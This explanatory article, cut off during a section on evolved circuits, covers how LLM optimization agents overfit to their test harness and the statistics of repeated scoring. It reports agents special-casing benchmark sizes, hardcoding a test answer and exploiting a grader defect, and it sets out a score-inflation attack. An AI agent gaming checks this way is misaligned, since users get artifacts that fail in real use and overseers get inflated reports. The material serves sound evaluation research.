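# How long-running optimization agents overfit to their test environment

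## What it means for an optimizer to overfit to its test environment

An optimization agent is a program that repeatedly changes an artifact to improve its score, without a person approving each step. The artifact may be a piece of software, a set of instructions for a language model or a recipe for training one. Today the agent is often a large language model that can edit files and run code, and it may work for hours. The score depends on both the artifact and the test environment, which includes the chip, the test inputs and the way the clock measures time. An agent that searches long enough can find changes that raise the score only because of quirks in that environment. On another machine, or with other inputs, the gain shrinks or vanishes, and sometimes the artifact does worse than the version it replaced. This is called environment-specific overfitting, by analogy with a statistical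 model that fits the peculiarities of its sample and then predicts new data badly.

### The optimization loop

*Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa et al., 2026) describes the basic procedure in the form that Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch experiment made popular. An engineer freezes a dataset and a scoring script, and gives the agent one file to edit. The agent changes the file and runs the script. It keeps the change if the score improves, and otherwise resets the file and tries something else. The code that runs and scores each candidate is called the harness, and the best version so far, which the next proposal has to beat, is called the incumbent.

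Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, gives the keep-or-discard rule in symbols. The artifacts there are kernels, small programs that each perform one computation, usually on a graphics processor (GPU). Write $\kappa_k$ for the proposal in round $k$, $\kappa_k^{\star}$ for the incumbent after that round, and $S$ for the visible score, which is the score the agent receives during the search. Then

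$$\kappa_k^{\star} = \begin{cases} \kappa_k & \text{if } S(\kappa_k) > S(\kappa_{k-1}^{\star}) \\ \kappa_{k-1}^{\star} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Gallego's harness also returned compiler messages, the speed on each test setting and a verdict on correctness, which the agent could use when writing its next proposal. But whether a proposal was kept depended only on a comparison between two numbers. A change that improved the kernel everywhere and one that happened to suit the test settings were treated the same if they raised $S$ by the same amount.

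Loops like this are older than language-model agents. Fortune (2026) reported that some critics of Karpathy's experiment saw it as little more than a piece of AutoML, the automated search for model designs and settings that large AI labs have run for years. But AutoML tends to pick its changes by random variation or evolutionary algorithms, while a language-model agent can read research papers and form hypotheses. The agent can also read any part of the harness it can access and work out which inputs the scoring script uses.

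Some designers try to rule this out in the instructions. In *Optimizing the Optimizer* (2026), an agent searched for faster algorithms for molecular relaxation, the computation that moves a molecule's atoms into a stable arrangement. Its instructions allowed it to change only one algorithm file. They prohibited changes to the evaluator, the convergence criteria and the set of molecules, as well as code that recognizes particular molecules. Locking the scorer alone would not prevent such code, because an agent can fit its own file to the test molecules without changing the harness.

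### How the test environment gets into the artifact

The test environment is everything the score depends on besides the artifact: hardware, compiler, inputs, random seeds, time limit and method of measurement.

An optimization can depend on the hardware without any visible trace in the code. One of Gallego's kernels performs a kind of multiplication common in cryptography, and the model rewrote one of its subroutines to use small lookup tables. In the mode that the harness measured, each GPU thread runs code containing three copies of the subroutine, and the kernel became 2.10 times as fast as the original. Another mode, which the search never ran, puts fifteen copies in each thread. Those copies need more registers (the chip's small, fastest storage) than the thread has, so data spills into slower memory and the kernel drops to 0.34 times the original speed. The gain therefore depended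 on the size of the chip's register file.

Overfitting through the data channel occurred in a study by Askarbekuly and colleagues, who had agents write a program to identify the verses in an error-ridden speech transcript of a Quran recitation. One finished program included a lookup entry that mapped a single garbled transcript straight to the right verse number, which fixes only that recording.

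As an example of overfitting to timing, suppose an agent is scored on the quality of a language model after five minutes of training on one GPU. A small model gets through more text in five minutes than a large one, so the agent keeps shrinking the model and the score keeps improving. The result is a good model for five-minute training runs, but the user may care about longer runs, and a larger model might well do better after five days.

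### An example with three sizes

Suppose an agent is optimizing a program that blurs square images. The harness times the program on images 256, 512 and 1,024 pixels wide, and the visible score is the average speedup over the original program. The users also have images 768 pixels wide, which the harness does not test.

| Image width | In the harness | Original | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
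| 256 | yes | 4 ms | 2.5 ms | 2 ms |
| 512 | yes | 16 ms | 10 ms | 8 ms |
| 1,024 | yes | 64 ms | 40 ms | 32 ms |
| Visible score | | 1.0 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 768 | no | 36 ms | 36 ms | 45 ms |

In round 1 the agent adds a branch. If the width is 256, 512 or 1,024, the program runs code written for exactly that width; otherwise it runs the old general code. This doesn't make any images slower. In round 2 the agent changes the order in which the program stores pixels in memory, to suit the special code. The general code now has to restore the old order before it can start, which takes 9 milliseconds at 768 pixels. The harness never runs the general code, so it doesn't measure this delay, and the loop keeps the change. The visible score has doubled, but the 768-pixel images take 25% longer than they did at the start.

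Code whose behavior depends on recognizing the test setting is called fingerprinting, and Gallego found kernels that do this. One of them, for a three-dimensional Fourier transform, checked the size of its input. It ran 2.95 times as fast as the original on the sizes in the harness. On a size not in the harness, it fell back on a method whose work grows with the square of the size, and ran at 0.23 times the original speed.

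### Why nothing looks wrong

The blur program compiles, and its output is correct at every width, including 768. Rerunning it would give the same three timings. An agent that runs every available check will find no fault, because the harness determines what it can check. *EvoSkill v2* (2026), which describes a system that writes and revises skills for AI agents, likewise observes that when an optimizer reads the test questions and overfits to them, the run "looks exactly like a run that worked."

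An optimizer can overfit without anyone intending it. Gallego's models were not told to game the benchmark, and the task descriptions asked for code that works for any setting. Sometimes a model was open about the shortcut in its reasoning, as when one justified a special case "since the benchmark sizes are already known". But in ten rounds of reasoning about the multiplication kernel, the model never mentioned the mode in which the kernel later ran so slowly. Selection is enough to explain both cases, because a loop that tries many changes and keeps those that raise the visible score will keep some that improve only that score, whatever the reasoning behind them.

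Detecting overfitting requires scoring the artifact in a held-out environment, meaning inputs, settings or machines that the search never used. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) includes this requirement in its definition of autonomous optimization, which has four parts: the material the agent may modify, an objective, a development evaluator the agent may consult freely, and a test evaluator that must not guide the search. Both evaluators apply the same objective to different evidence. A candidate solves the task only if its gain on the development evaluator transfers, meaning that it holds under the test evaluator too.

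### Four explanations for a higher score

When the visible score goes up, the artifact may have improved in general. It may instead have specialized, which is sound engineering: it got better at its users' particular job by relying on features that the test environment shares with the place of use. It may have overfit, so that the gain depends on features that the place of use lacks. Or it may not have improved at all, and the measurement was lucky. Further measurements can distinguish these cases, which look the same in a single score.

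| Source of the gain | Same test environment, measured again | Place of use | Other places |
|---|---|---|---|
| General improvement | stays | stays | stays |
| Specialization | stays | stays | may vanish |
| Environment-specific overfitting | stays | shrinks or vanishes | may vanish |
| Measurement noise | vanishes | absent | absent |

Noise matters more in a loop than in a single experiment because the loop keeps whichever version scores best. Suppose fifty versions of a program are equally fast, and the timer has a random error of about 2%. If the errors follow a bell curve, the luckiest version will typically look 4 to 5% faster than the rest. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) finds that in loops that rewrite a language model's instructions, the winning version's validation score overstates its gain on held-out questions. Measuring again does not always expose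 such luck. If the score is accuracy on a fixed set of sixteen questions, a version that happens to suit those questions may get the same score every time. This kind of noise overlaps with overfitting to data, and only new questions reveal it.

The boundary between specialization and overfitting depends on facts outside the program. A company whose cameras produce only 512-pixel and 1,024-pixel images would be delighted with the blur program. For a mixed workload, let $p$ be the share of the original running time that went to the three tested widths, and suppose that all other widths slow down as 768 does, by a factor of 1.25. The new running time, as a fraction of the old, is

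$$\frac{p}{2} + 1.25\,(1-p),$$

which is below 1 only if $p$ is greater than one third. A photo service that spends a tenth of its time on the tested widths would find the "twice as fast" program 17.5% slower.

A gain that fails to appear elsewhere is not always a sign of overfitting. Gallego describes a kernel that became 1.40 times as fast on the tested sizes but gained only 1% on a much larger one. At that size, the chip's memory was already delivering data as fast as it could for both the old and new kernels, so no change to the code could have made it noticeably faster.

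### Profile-guided optimization

Profile-guided optimization is a standard compiler technique that deliberately fits a program to its observed workload. An engineer runs the program on typical inputs and records where it spends most of its time. The compiler then uses this record, called a profile, to rebuild the program. For example, it may copy the code of a frequently used function into the places that call it, which avoids the overhead of the call. The Go programming language's official guide, *Profile-guided optimization*, reports that the technique makes a representative set of programs about 2 to 14% faster. The practice is generally considered legitimate, but it works only as well as the profile matches later use. *From Profiling to Optimization*, a survey by Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), still lists changing inputs and moves between processor architectures among the open problems.

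Da Silva, Leite and Pereira (2025), in *Multi-Language Benchmark Generation via L-Systems*, measured what happens as use drifts away from the profile. They generated four programs whose branches depend on the bits of one number. They profiled each program with a single bit set, compiled it with clang using that profile, and then ran it with more and more bits set, so that execution strayed further from the profiled path. Three of the programs ran up to about twice as fast as the ordinary build near the profiled path, and this advantage faded to nothing far from it. The largest program ran more than 2.2 times as fast on the profiled path but became slower than the ordinary build as the paths diverged. Da Silva and colleagues call this profile overfitting. They also saw more cache misses (when the processor has to fetch data from slower memory), and suspect that the compiler had copied functions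 into the favored path and left calls elsewhere at a disadvantage.

It is less clear how common such losses are. Go's guide says that an unrepresentative profile should bring little or no benefit but should not make a program slower than it would be without one. *Stale Profile Matching* (2024) warns that it can. In the clang experiment, one artificial program out of four ran slower with a bad profile than with none, so a bad profile seems more likely to lose the expected speedup than to slow a program down.

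Two services might run the same database program, one mostly to read data and the other mostly to write it. A build optimized with the reading service's profile suits that service well but may do little for the other. Go's guide lists three options: a separate build for each workload, one build for the most important workload, or one build from a merged profile, which probably brings modest gains to all. Whoever runs the services has to choose, because the code doesn't determine which option is best.

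Test inputs chosen to be typical can still be unrepresentative. SPEC CPU 2026, a standard set of 52 programs for comparing processors, has full-length inputs and shorter "train" inputs. *SPEC CPU2026 Under the Microscope* (2026) reports that on the train inputs, 36 of the 52 programs complete instructions at a rate within 20% of their full-length rate. But programs with similar rates can still behave very differently on the two inputs. The Python interpreter in the set comes within 5% of its full-length rate, yet its instruction-cache misses fall to 15% of the full-length figure. *Control-Flow Profiling for Workload Representativeness* (2026) adds that a short run can reach the same code as a long one and still misrepresent which parts of it matter most. An agent that tunes against a shorter input can therefore overfit to it even when overall measurements are close to those of the full-length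 run.

SPEC, the organization behind that benchmark set, has had to write the boundary down. It bans any "benchmark special", a performance method so narrowly tuned to a benchmark that it would not reasonably apply to independently written, real programs. Code may not recognize a benchmark by its name or file path. Checking the hardware, such as the size of a cache line, is not in itself a violation. Profile-guided optimization is allowed in results that tune each program separately, but not in those that apply one set of options to all. A vendor can clear a disputed method by showing that it also speeds up at least one independent, real program by more than 1.75%, comparing the median of ten runs with the method on and off.

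That test suits a compiler, which has to serve many programs, but it is harder to apply to an agent that improves one program for one user. In *PERFOPT-Bench*, a benchmark for agents that speed up software, Cui, Ma and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that studied how the validator exercised the program and reshaped the source code to fit. This looked at first like profile-guided optimization, but they ruled it a shortcut because the speedup was specific to the evaluator's procedure rather than general to the class of problems the task represented. Their criterion is whether the speedup remains when the benchmark's contents are swapped for equivalent ones. They concede that the boundary varies by case, since a user may want a program tuned for one fixed workload. So someone has to state the intended range of use before anyone can say whether an agent overfitted.

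### Relation to reward hacking

Reward hacking means raising a score in ways that defeat its purpose. It overlaps with environment-specific overfitting, and the lookup entry for a garbled transcript is an example of both. But an agent that chooses a memory layout based on unrepresentative inputs has overfitted without exploiting anything. A hack can also transfer well to new tasks. An earlier version of the system in EvoSkill v2 found a defect in a spreadsheet benchmark's grader and wrote a skill to exploit it. Withholding the test tasks from the agent does not prevent such a hack, because the same faulty grader may reward it on tasks the agent has never seen.

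## Theory of how repeated scoring inflates a score

A loop can overstate its gains by picking the best of many noisy scores. Using each score to shape the next proposal can have a much larger effect, because the search gradually picks up information about the particular test cases. Statisticians have worked out how large both effects can get and how a harness can limit them.

### The best of K equal candidates

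Suppose an agent writes $K$ versions of a program, all equally fast, and times each one once. Write $q$ for their true score and $\sigma$ for the standard deviation of the timing error, and assume that the errors are independent and follow a bell curve. Version $i$ then scores $q + \sigma Z_i$, where $Z_i$ is a standard normal variable, and the winner scores $q + \sigma \max_i Z_i$. On average the winner looks better than it is by $\sigma z_K$, where $z_K$ is the expected value of the largest of $K$ standard normal draws. All $K$ draws fall below $x$ with probability $\Phi(x)^K$, where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function and $\varphi$ its density. Differentiating this gives the density of the maximum, so

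$$z_K = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\,K\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{K-1}\,dx.$$

| Versions tried ($K$) | $z_K$ | Apparent gain with 2% timing noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 4 | 1.03 | 2.1% |
| 16 | 1.77 | 3.5% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 5.0% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 6.5% |

With 2% noise, the best of 100 identical programs looks about 5% faster than it is. Further attempts add little. For any $\lambda > 0$,

$$e^{\lambda z_K} \le \mathbb{E}\,e^{\lambda \max_i Z_i} \le \sum_{i=1}^{K} \mathbb{E}\,e^{\lambda Z_i} = K e^{\lambda^2/2},$$

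and setting $\lambda = \sqrt{2\ln K}$ gives $z_K \le \sqrt{2 \ln K}$. People often use this limit as an estimate, but *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* warns that it is accurate only for large $K$. At $K = 4$ it gives 1.67, when the true value is 1.03.

The bias arises whether or not the noise follows a bell curve. *Valuing Winners* (2026) derives it from Jensen's inequality, which implies that the expected maximum of several noisy estimates is at least as large as the maximum of their expected values. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) proves that real differences between candidates can only reduce the bias, so it is largest when all candidates are equally good. If one version is 20% faster than all the others, for example, it wins because it is faster, and luck has little effect.

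In practice, candidates differ a little. Suppose the true speeds of 100 versions vary by 1% around their average and the timing noise is still 2%. The measured speeds then vary by $\sqrt{1^2 + 2^2} \approx 2.24\%$, and the winner looks about 5.6% faster than the average version. True speed differences account for only a fifth of the measured variance, so on average they account for a fifth of the winner's lead, or about 1.1%.

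Keeping only measured improvements adds a separate bias. If a proposal makes the program worse by one standard deviation of the noise, the loop usually rejects it. When the loop does accept it, the measurement has overstated the proposal's effect by 1.53 standard deviations on average.

Measuring the winner again reveals whether its score came from a lucky timing measurement, but not whether it came from luck with a fixed set of test questions. This second kind of luck can be large. In the experiments of *The Winner's Curse*, the final score on a reused set of 16 questions exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 percentage points, compared with 1 to 5 points for a set of 256.

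A lucky incumbent also raises the score that its successors must beat. With 16 questions, the measured gains of versions that replaced an already selected incumbent were inflated by 5.2 points on average, whereas a model with fresh questions predicts 9.7. This fits an effect called lock-in, in which the loop keeps a version it chose partly by luck. Lock-in could also make a loop reject real improvements, although the experiments did not isolate that effect.

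### When each score shapes the next proposal

If an engineer lists $k$ candidates in advance and scores them all on the same $n$ test cases, the largest error grows only as $\sqrt{\ln k / n}$, so it is not much larger for a thousand candidates than for a hundred. An agent, however, writes each candidate after seeing how the earlier ones scored, so its candidates are not listed in advance.

Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, distinguish the candidates' dependence on the test data from two other effects, selection within a round and testing over many rounds. Those two effects would occur even with new test data every time, and standard corrections for multiple comparisons deal with them. But these corrections assume that the candidates do not depend on the test data, which is false when a loop reuses that data.

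*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that inflates a score much more than picking the best of many random submissions. A competition hides the correct yes-or-no labels for $n$ cases and reports the accuracy of each submission. The attacker submits $k$ random answer sheets, keeps those that score above one half, and takes a majority vote among them on every case. With 4,000 labels and 1,000 random sheets, the luckiest sheet should score about 52.6% and the majority vote about 61%, but on new cases both are right half the time. The inflation from the vote grows as $\sqrt{k/n}$, much faster than the $\sqrt{\ln k/n}$ from picking the luckiest sheet, because the vote combines a little information from every reported score.

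Adaptive data analysis, the study of such problems, began with *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014). An early result was that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient method can accurately answer many more than $n^2$ adaptively chosen questions from $n$ data points. Practical remedies get around this limit by giving the analyst less information than they would like.

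### Gallego's bound

Gallego applies this theory to the keep-or-discard loop. In the model, a setting is one configuration in which the harness can run a program, such as an input size together with its data. The harness has a pool of $N$ settings, drawn independently from a distribution $P_0$. Candidate $c$ earns a score $Y(c,\xi)$ on setting $\xi$, and $B$ is the distance between the lowest and highest possible scores. The true score $J$ averages over everything $P_0$ could produce, while the visible score $\hat J$ averages over the pool:

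$$J(c) = \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim P_0} Y(c,\xi), \qquad \hat J(c) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} Y(c,\xi_i).$$

In each round, the agent proposes a candidate, and the harness scores it and returns one of a finite set of $A$ messages. Each message carries $\log_2 A$ bits, and $k$ is the total number of bits over the run. If the harness returns only "keep" or "discard", ten rounds give $k = 10$. The agent may use these messages in any way.

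Now choose an allowed chance of error $\beta$ and set

$$r = B\sqrt{\frac{(k+1)\ln 2 + \ln(1/\beta)}{2N}}.$$

Gallego proves that with probability at least $1-\beta$, no candidate's visible score exceeds its true score by more than $r$, no matter how the agent chose its proposals.

The proof starts from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages. For one candidate fixed before the pool is drawn, the chance that $\hat J$ exceeds $J$ by more than $r$ is at most $e^{-2Nr^2/B^2}$. The agent's later candidates depend on the pool, so the inequality does not apply to them directly. Gallego solves this by counting the possible feedback histories.

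If the agent's internal randomness is fixed, its first proposal is a fixed program. After a one-bit reply, its second proposal can be only one of two programs, and after another reply, its third can be only one of four. This whole tree of programs could be written out before the pool is drawn. For three rounds the tree holds seven programs, or eight with the starting version, and in general it holds at most $2^{k+1}$. The pool determines only which path the run takes through the tree, so it is enough for every program in the tree to have an accurate score. If each score has a probability of at most $\beta/2^{k+1}$ of being inaccurate, the probability that any of them is inaccurate is at most $\beta$. Solving $e^{-2Nr^2/B^2} = \beta/2^{k+1}$ for $r$ gives the formula.

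Gallego's worked example has ten rounds, three settings and $\beta = 0.05$, close to the conditions in the kernel experiments. With one bit per round,

$$r = B\sqrt{\frac{11 \times 0.693 + 3.00}{6}} \approx 1.33\,B.$$

This exceeds the whole range of the score, so the bound doesn't rule anything out. To guarantee the score to within $0.1B$, the harness would need about 530 settings. The actual harness returned three speeds per round, which total 1,920 bits over the run as 64-bit numbers.

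| Feedback | $k$ | $r$ with 3 settings | Settings needed for $r = 0.1B$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One proposal, no reply used | 0 | $0.78B$ | about 185 |
| Ten one-bit replies | 10 | $1.33B$ | about 530 |
| Ten replies of three 64-bit numbers | 1,920 | $14.9B$ | about 67,000 |

The top row, which follows from the same formula, shows that three settings are too few to certify much even without any reuse. Ten bits of feedback roughly triple the number of settings required, and detailed feedback increases it far more. The bottom row also assumes that the harness keeps reporting only three numbers as the pool grows. If it reported a 64-bit speed for every setting, $k$ would grow in proportion to $N$, and $r$ would stay near $14.9B$ however many settings the engineer added.

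### An attack that needs only yes-or-no answers

Without further assumptions, no proof could shrink $r$ by more than a constant factor, because Gallego also constructs an attack that inflates the score at the same rate. The attack requires programs that can recognize their setting. Suppose a program can sort settings into $m$ equally likely groups, and can be made to score $\delta$ higher or lower on any group.

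The agent pairs the groups. For each pair, it submits a program that is fast on one group and slow on the other, and checks whether this beats a program that treats all groups alike. The result shows which group has more members in the pool. After $m/2$ comparisons, the agent submits a final program that is fast on the more common group of every pair and slow on the less common one.

Across all possible settings, the speedups and slowdowns cancel exactly, so the final program is no better than the plain one. They do not cancel on the pool. Each group has about $N/m$ members there, and by chance the two counts in a pair differ by about $(2/\sqrt{\pi})\sqrt{N/m}$. Each extra member is worth $\delta/N$, so the $m/2$ pairs together inflate the score by about

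$$\frac{m}{2}\cdot\frac{2}{\sqrt{\pi}}\sqrt{\frac{N}{m}}\cdot\frac{\delta}{N} \approx 0.56\,\delta\sqrt{\frac{m}{N}}.$$

Gallego's simulations give this value. The theorem guarantees a smaller amount, $\tfrac{1}{8}\delta\sqrt{m/N}$, when $m$ is at most $N/4$. With 48 settings, 12 groups and the largest possible $\delta$, six yes-or-no answers inflate the score by about 14 points out of 100 in simulation, and the theorem guarantees an average inflation of at least 3 points. Since the attack uses $k = m/2$ bits, its effect grows as $\sqrt{k/N}$, just as $r$ does. Gallego checked both theorems with the proof checker Lean, taking two classical inequalities as given.

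The attack compares every program with the same plain program. A strict keep-or-discard loop compares each proposal with the incumbent, which may change, so the attack would need some adjustment. But if a harness reports scores, the agent can compare any of the scored programs.

### Settings that nobody can guess

A program can recognize a setting most easily when the setting is enumerable, meaning that it comes from a short list. For example, the encryption standards Kyber and Dilithium fix their moduli at 3329 and 8380417, so a programmer who knows the standards can write a special branch for each. If an input size is instead drawn at random from 100,000 possibilities, a branch written for any particular size will almost never run.

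Gallego makes this precise for programs that treat at most $L$ named settings specially. If no setting has a probability above $p_{\max}$, the expected inflation is at most

$$2\,\delta L\sqrt{\frac{p_{\max}}{N}}.$$

With 2,048 settings in the pool, 128 named sizes and $p_{\max} = 0.00001$, the limit is about $0.018\,\delta$. The attack on an enumerable list of 128 groups achieves about $0.14\,\delta$ in simulation, roughly eight times as much.

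This result holds only if the list of named settings is fixed before the pool is drawn. An agent that can read the sizes in the harness can name exactly those sizes, however unlikely they were beforehand. Random sizes therefore give this protection only while they stay hidden from the agent.

Programs can also respond to ranges of values. Checking whether the size is below 30,000, for example, splits a huge set of possible sizes into two large groups without naming any of them. In a simulation with 25,600 equally likely settings, Gallego found that an attack based on ranges inflated the score more than 40 times as much as one based on single values. A program may also fit the statistics of the test data without checking anything. Hiding the settings does not prevent this kind of fit, which can be detected only by running the program on different data.

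### The reusable holdout

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, devised a way to consult hidden data many times without overfitting to them. The analyst works freely with a training set. A program called Thresholdout guards a second set, the holdout, and answers questions about averages, such as the accuracy of a classifier. For each question it does the following:

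1. Compute the average on the training set and on the holdout.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, blurred by random noise, return the training average.
3. Otherwise return the holdout average plus random noise, redraw the noise in the threshold, and subtract one from a fixed budget.
4. Stop answering once the budget reaches zero.

When the training data give nearly the right answer, the analyst learns only that the answer is close. The noise provides differential privacy, a property first developed to protect personal records, which means that replacing any one case in the holdout barely changes the probability of any answer. The analyst therefore cannot detect individual cases, and so cannot fit their quirks.

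A holdout of $n$ independent cases can support a number of questions that grows exponentially with $n$, provided that fewer than roughly $n^2$ of them are overfitted. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) notes this quadratic limit and proposes a mechanism that returns only yes or no. An optimization agent would use up this allowance quickly, because it tunes its proposals against its own development settings, and every proposal that overfits them enough to exceed the threshold counts toward the limit.

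Dwork and colleagues tested Thresholdout on pure noise. They generated 10,000 training cases and 10,000 holdout cases, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label. The analyst selected attributes whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets, and built a classifier from 500 of them. Its accuracy was over 63% on both sets, although no classifier can do better than 50% on new cases. When the analyst could access the holdout set only through Thresholdout, the reported accuracy stayed close to the true 50%. The experiment used a lower threshold and less noise than the theorem requires, so the guarantee doesn't cover it, but the result suggests that the method works in practice.

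### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's remedy is simpler, because it gives up on scoring every submission. The Ladder only keeps track of the best score so far. It works with losses, for which lower is better, and has a step size $\eta$:

1. Start with a best loss of infinity.
2. Compute the loss of each new submission on the hidden data.
3. If it is lower than the best loss by more than $\eta$, round it to the nearest multiple of $\eta$, and publish the result as the new best.
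4. Otherwise publish the old best again.

If the step is 0.02 and the current best loss is 0.30, a submission with a loss of 0.295 gets the answer 0.30, and the submitter cannot tell whether it was slightly better or much worse. A submission with a loss of 0.275 gets the answer 0.28.

The guarantee again comes from counting possible histories. A loss between 0 and 1 can fall by $\eta$ only about $1/\eta$ times, so a complete record needs to list only the rounds with an improvement and the values published in them. After $k$ submissions this takes roughly $(1/\eta)\log k$ bits, which by the earlier argument allows a sampling error of about $\sqrt{\log k/(\eta n)}$. Rounding adds an error of about $\eta$. A smaller $\eta$ reduces the rounding error but increases the sampling error by allowing more histories, and the two balance when $\eta$ is about $(\log k/n)^{1/3}$. Going from 100 to 10,000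 submissions then raises the worst-case error by about a quarter, compared with a tenfold increase on a leaderboard that reports every score.

A fixed step is hard to choose in advance, so Blum and Hardt also give a version that compares the new submission with the best one case by case and requires an improvement of at least one standard error. They call this test a heuristic because the submissions already depend on the data.

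The protection weakens when one participant has several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that with $M$ accounts, the number of test cases needed for an error of $\varepsilon$ grows as $M/\varepsilon^3$, ignoring logarithmic factors. Parallel agents that share their results would cause the same problem.

Blum and Hardt suggest that the Ladder algorithm may help explain why reused test sets often remain reliable. An analyst who checks only whether the latest model is clearly better than the previous best is in effect running it. The loop in Gallego's experiments differs because it has no margin, so any increase counts, and because its harness also reports the speed on every setting.

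### Stricter rules for agents

In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) reduced the Ladder's reply to a single bit, improved or not, and used it with agents that do machine-learning research. They allowed 50 submissions and at most seven improvements. The first submission always counts as an improvement, so there are $\binom{49}{6}$, or about 14 million, possible histories at the seventh improvement. That is few enough to certify the agent's accuracy to within 4.7 percentage points with 5,000 validation cases. On all eight datasets, the agents did at least as well with one-bit replies as with full scores.

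Sun and colleagues built a promotion rule called REUSE on the same principle. REUSE compares each candidate with the incumbent on a hidden test set and tells the agent only which candidate, if any, replaced the incumbent. At round $t$, after $p$ promotions with $K$ candidates per round, there are $\binom{t-1}{p}K^p$ possible histories. REUSE divides the allowed chance of error among all of them, so it requires stronger evidence as the run goes on. Sun and colleagues prove that some growth is necessary, because if a threshold rule raises its threshold too slowly, a suitably designed proposer can eventually force a false promotion, even though it sees only the decisions.

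One test of REUSE used a classification task for which a language model proposed up to eight changes per round over 200 rounds. With 2,000 test cases, a rule that took the best-looking candidate made 75 false promotions across 30 runs, about a fifth of all its promotions, while REUSE made none. The final improvement was almost the same, 7.02 percentage points with REUSE and 7.04 without it, so the false promotions did little lasting harm.

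Such a rule overlooks small gains. For example, at round 100, after three promotions, suppose there are 2,000 test cases and a 5% chance of error over the whole run. If a candidate and the incumbent get different results on a tenth of the cases, the smallest reliably detectable improvement under the paper's formula is about 6 percentage points, which is larger than the gain from many useful optimizations.

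### How well the assumptions fit real harnesses

The bound assumes that the harness draws its settings independently from the distribution that matters to the user. Engineers usually choose a few convenient values by hand, such as three powers of two. Hand-picked values have no sampling error in the theorem's sense, and Gallego points out that only the range of the score then limits the possible inflation.

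A more basic limitation is that $J$ is an average over the same distribution that supplied the pool. A program can have an accurately certified score on that distribution and still fail on a kind of data or a machine outside it. The hardware sample is often a single chip. Timing ten thousand inputs on one GPU may show a lot about how the program performs across inputs, but the formula cannot certify its score on other machines.

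The attack assumes that programs can detect their setting, which is realistic for kernels. Harnesses commonly pass the input size to the program while it runs, so the program can branch on it. A kernel may even behave differently between settings without a branch, as with the multiplication kernel whose lookup tables overflowed the registers in the untested mode. A statistical model trained on separate data has less opportunity to do this, because it would have to identify particular validation cases and output the answer that raises the score on each.

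The upper bound covers every possible proposer, so nobody has to judge an agent's intentions to use it. The attack is designed to exploit the pool, and an ordinary language-model agent has no reason to follow its steps. Gallego's agents still found fingerprints, and 16 of their 53 gains failed to transfer. They were working on small fixed sets of settings, where an agent doesn't need to decode a series of yes-or-no answers.

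### Worst cases and typical runs

A worst-case bound on score inflation can be far above the inflation that usually occurs. In the experiment by Sun and colleagues, 200 rounds with nine possible decisions each amount to about 634 bits. If only those decisions count as feedback, Gallego's formula gives a maximum overstatement of about 33 percentage points. The rule that took the best-looking candidate overstated its final improvement by 0.43 points. Bertran and colleagues found gaps of 0 to 1.9 points between validation and held-out accuracy on the five datasets to which their bound applies. Overfitting in machine-learning competitions has also been smaller than the theory allows.

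Bertran and colleagues attribute this to good strategies having short descriptions. They had one agent search with full validation scores, compressed what it had found into a prompt of at most 32 tokens (words or pieces of words), and gave the prompt to a new agent with no access to the validation data. In 38 of 41 cases, the new agent matched the original result to within 5%. If 32 tokens are enough to specify a result, relatively few results are possible, so it is unlikely that any of them fits thousands of validation cases by accident. Even if the full record of the search is long, most of it did not affect the outcome.

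This explanation requires many test cases. A harness with three input sizes gives no such protection, because three numbers fit easily into 32 tokens. Short descriptions can therefore explain the small gaps in ordinary machine learning and still be consistent with frequent fingerprinting in kernels.

An agent's typical behavior also depends on its instructions and on what it can see. When Bertran and colleagues gave the same kind of agent direct access to the validation examples and told it to maximize the validation score by any means, that score was more than 10% better than the held-out score at 38 of 102 checkpoints. For several tasks, they had also shrunk the validation set or added wrong labels to encourage memorization. Small gaps between validation and held-out scores in earlier runs are weak evidence about a new run with different instructions or more access.

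## Case reports, from evolved circuits to AI-written GPU code

Gallego's bound assumes a known range of settings in which a program might run, so someone has to decide what counts as a setting. In the 1990s, engineers who used evolutionary algorithms to design electronic circuits found that their circuits were affected by features of the test environment that nobody had thought to include, such as the laboratory's temperature and a nearby computer. The engineers could heat the circuits, move them and disconnect parts of them, so they were able to explain the overfitting in unusual detail in their reports.

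### Thompson's tone discriminator

Thompson (1997), in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, set out to evolve a circuit that could tell two tones apart. The circuit ran on an FPGA (field-programmable gate array), a chip of small logic cells whose functions and connections the user sets by loading a string of bits. Thompson used a 10 × 10 corner of the chip's 64 × 64 cells. Each cell could receive signals only from its four neighbors, and 1,800 bits configured the corner.

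The circuit's output was supposed to sit at 5 volts for one tone and 0 volts for the other, with square waves of 1 kHz and 10 kHz as the tones. This would be easy with a clock, but Thompson provided neither a clock nor any components outside the chip. A signal crosses a cell in a few nanoseconds, and the periods of the tones are about five orders of magnitude longer. Many people thought the task was impossible.

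The search began with 50 random strings of bits. A computer loaded each string onto the real chip and played ten half-second bursts, five of each tone, in random order. During burst $t$ an electronic integrator added up the output voltage to give a reading $i_t$. If $S_1$ is the set of 1 kHz bursts and $S_{10}$ the set of 10 kHz bursts, the score was proportional to

$$\left|\,k_1\sum_{t\in S_1} i_t - k_2\sum_{t\in S_{10}} i_t\,\right|.$$

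The best string went into the next generation unchanged. The other 49 places went to offspring of the better strings, with an average of 2.7 random bit changes each.

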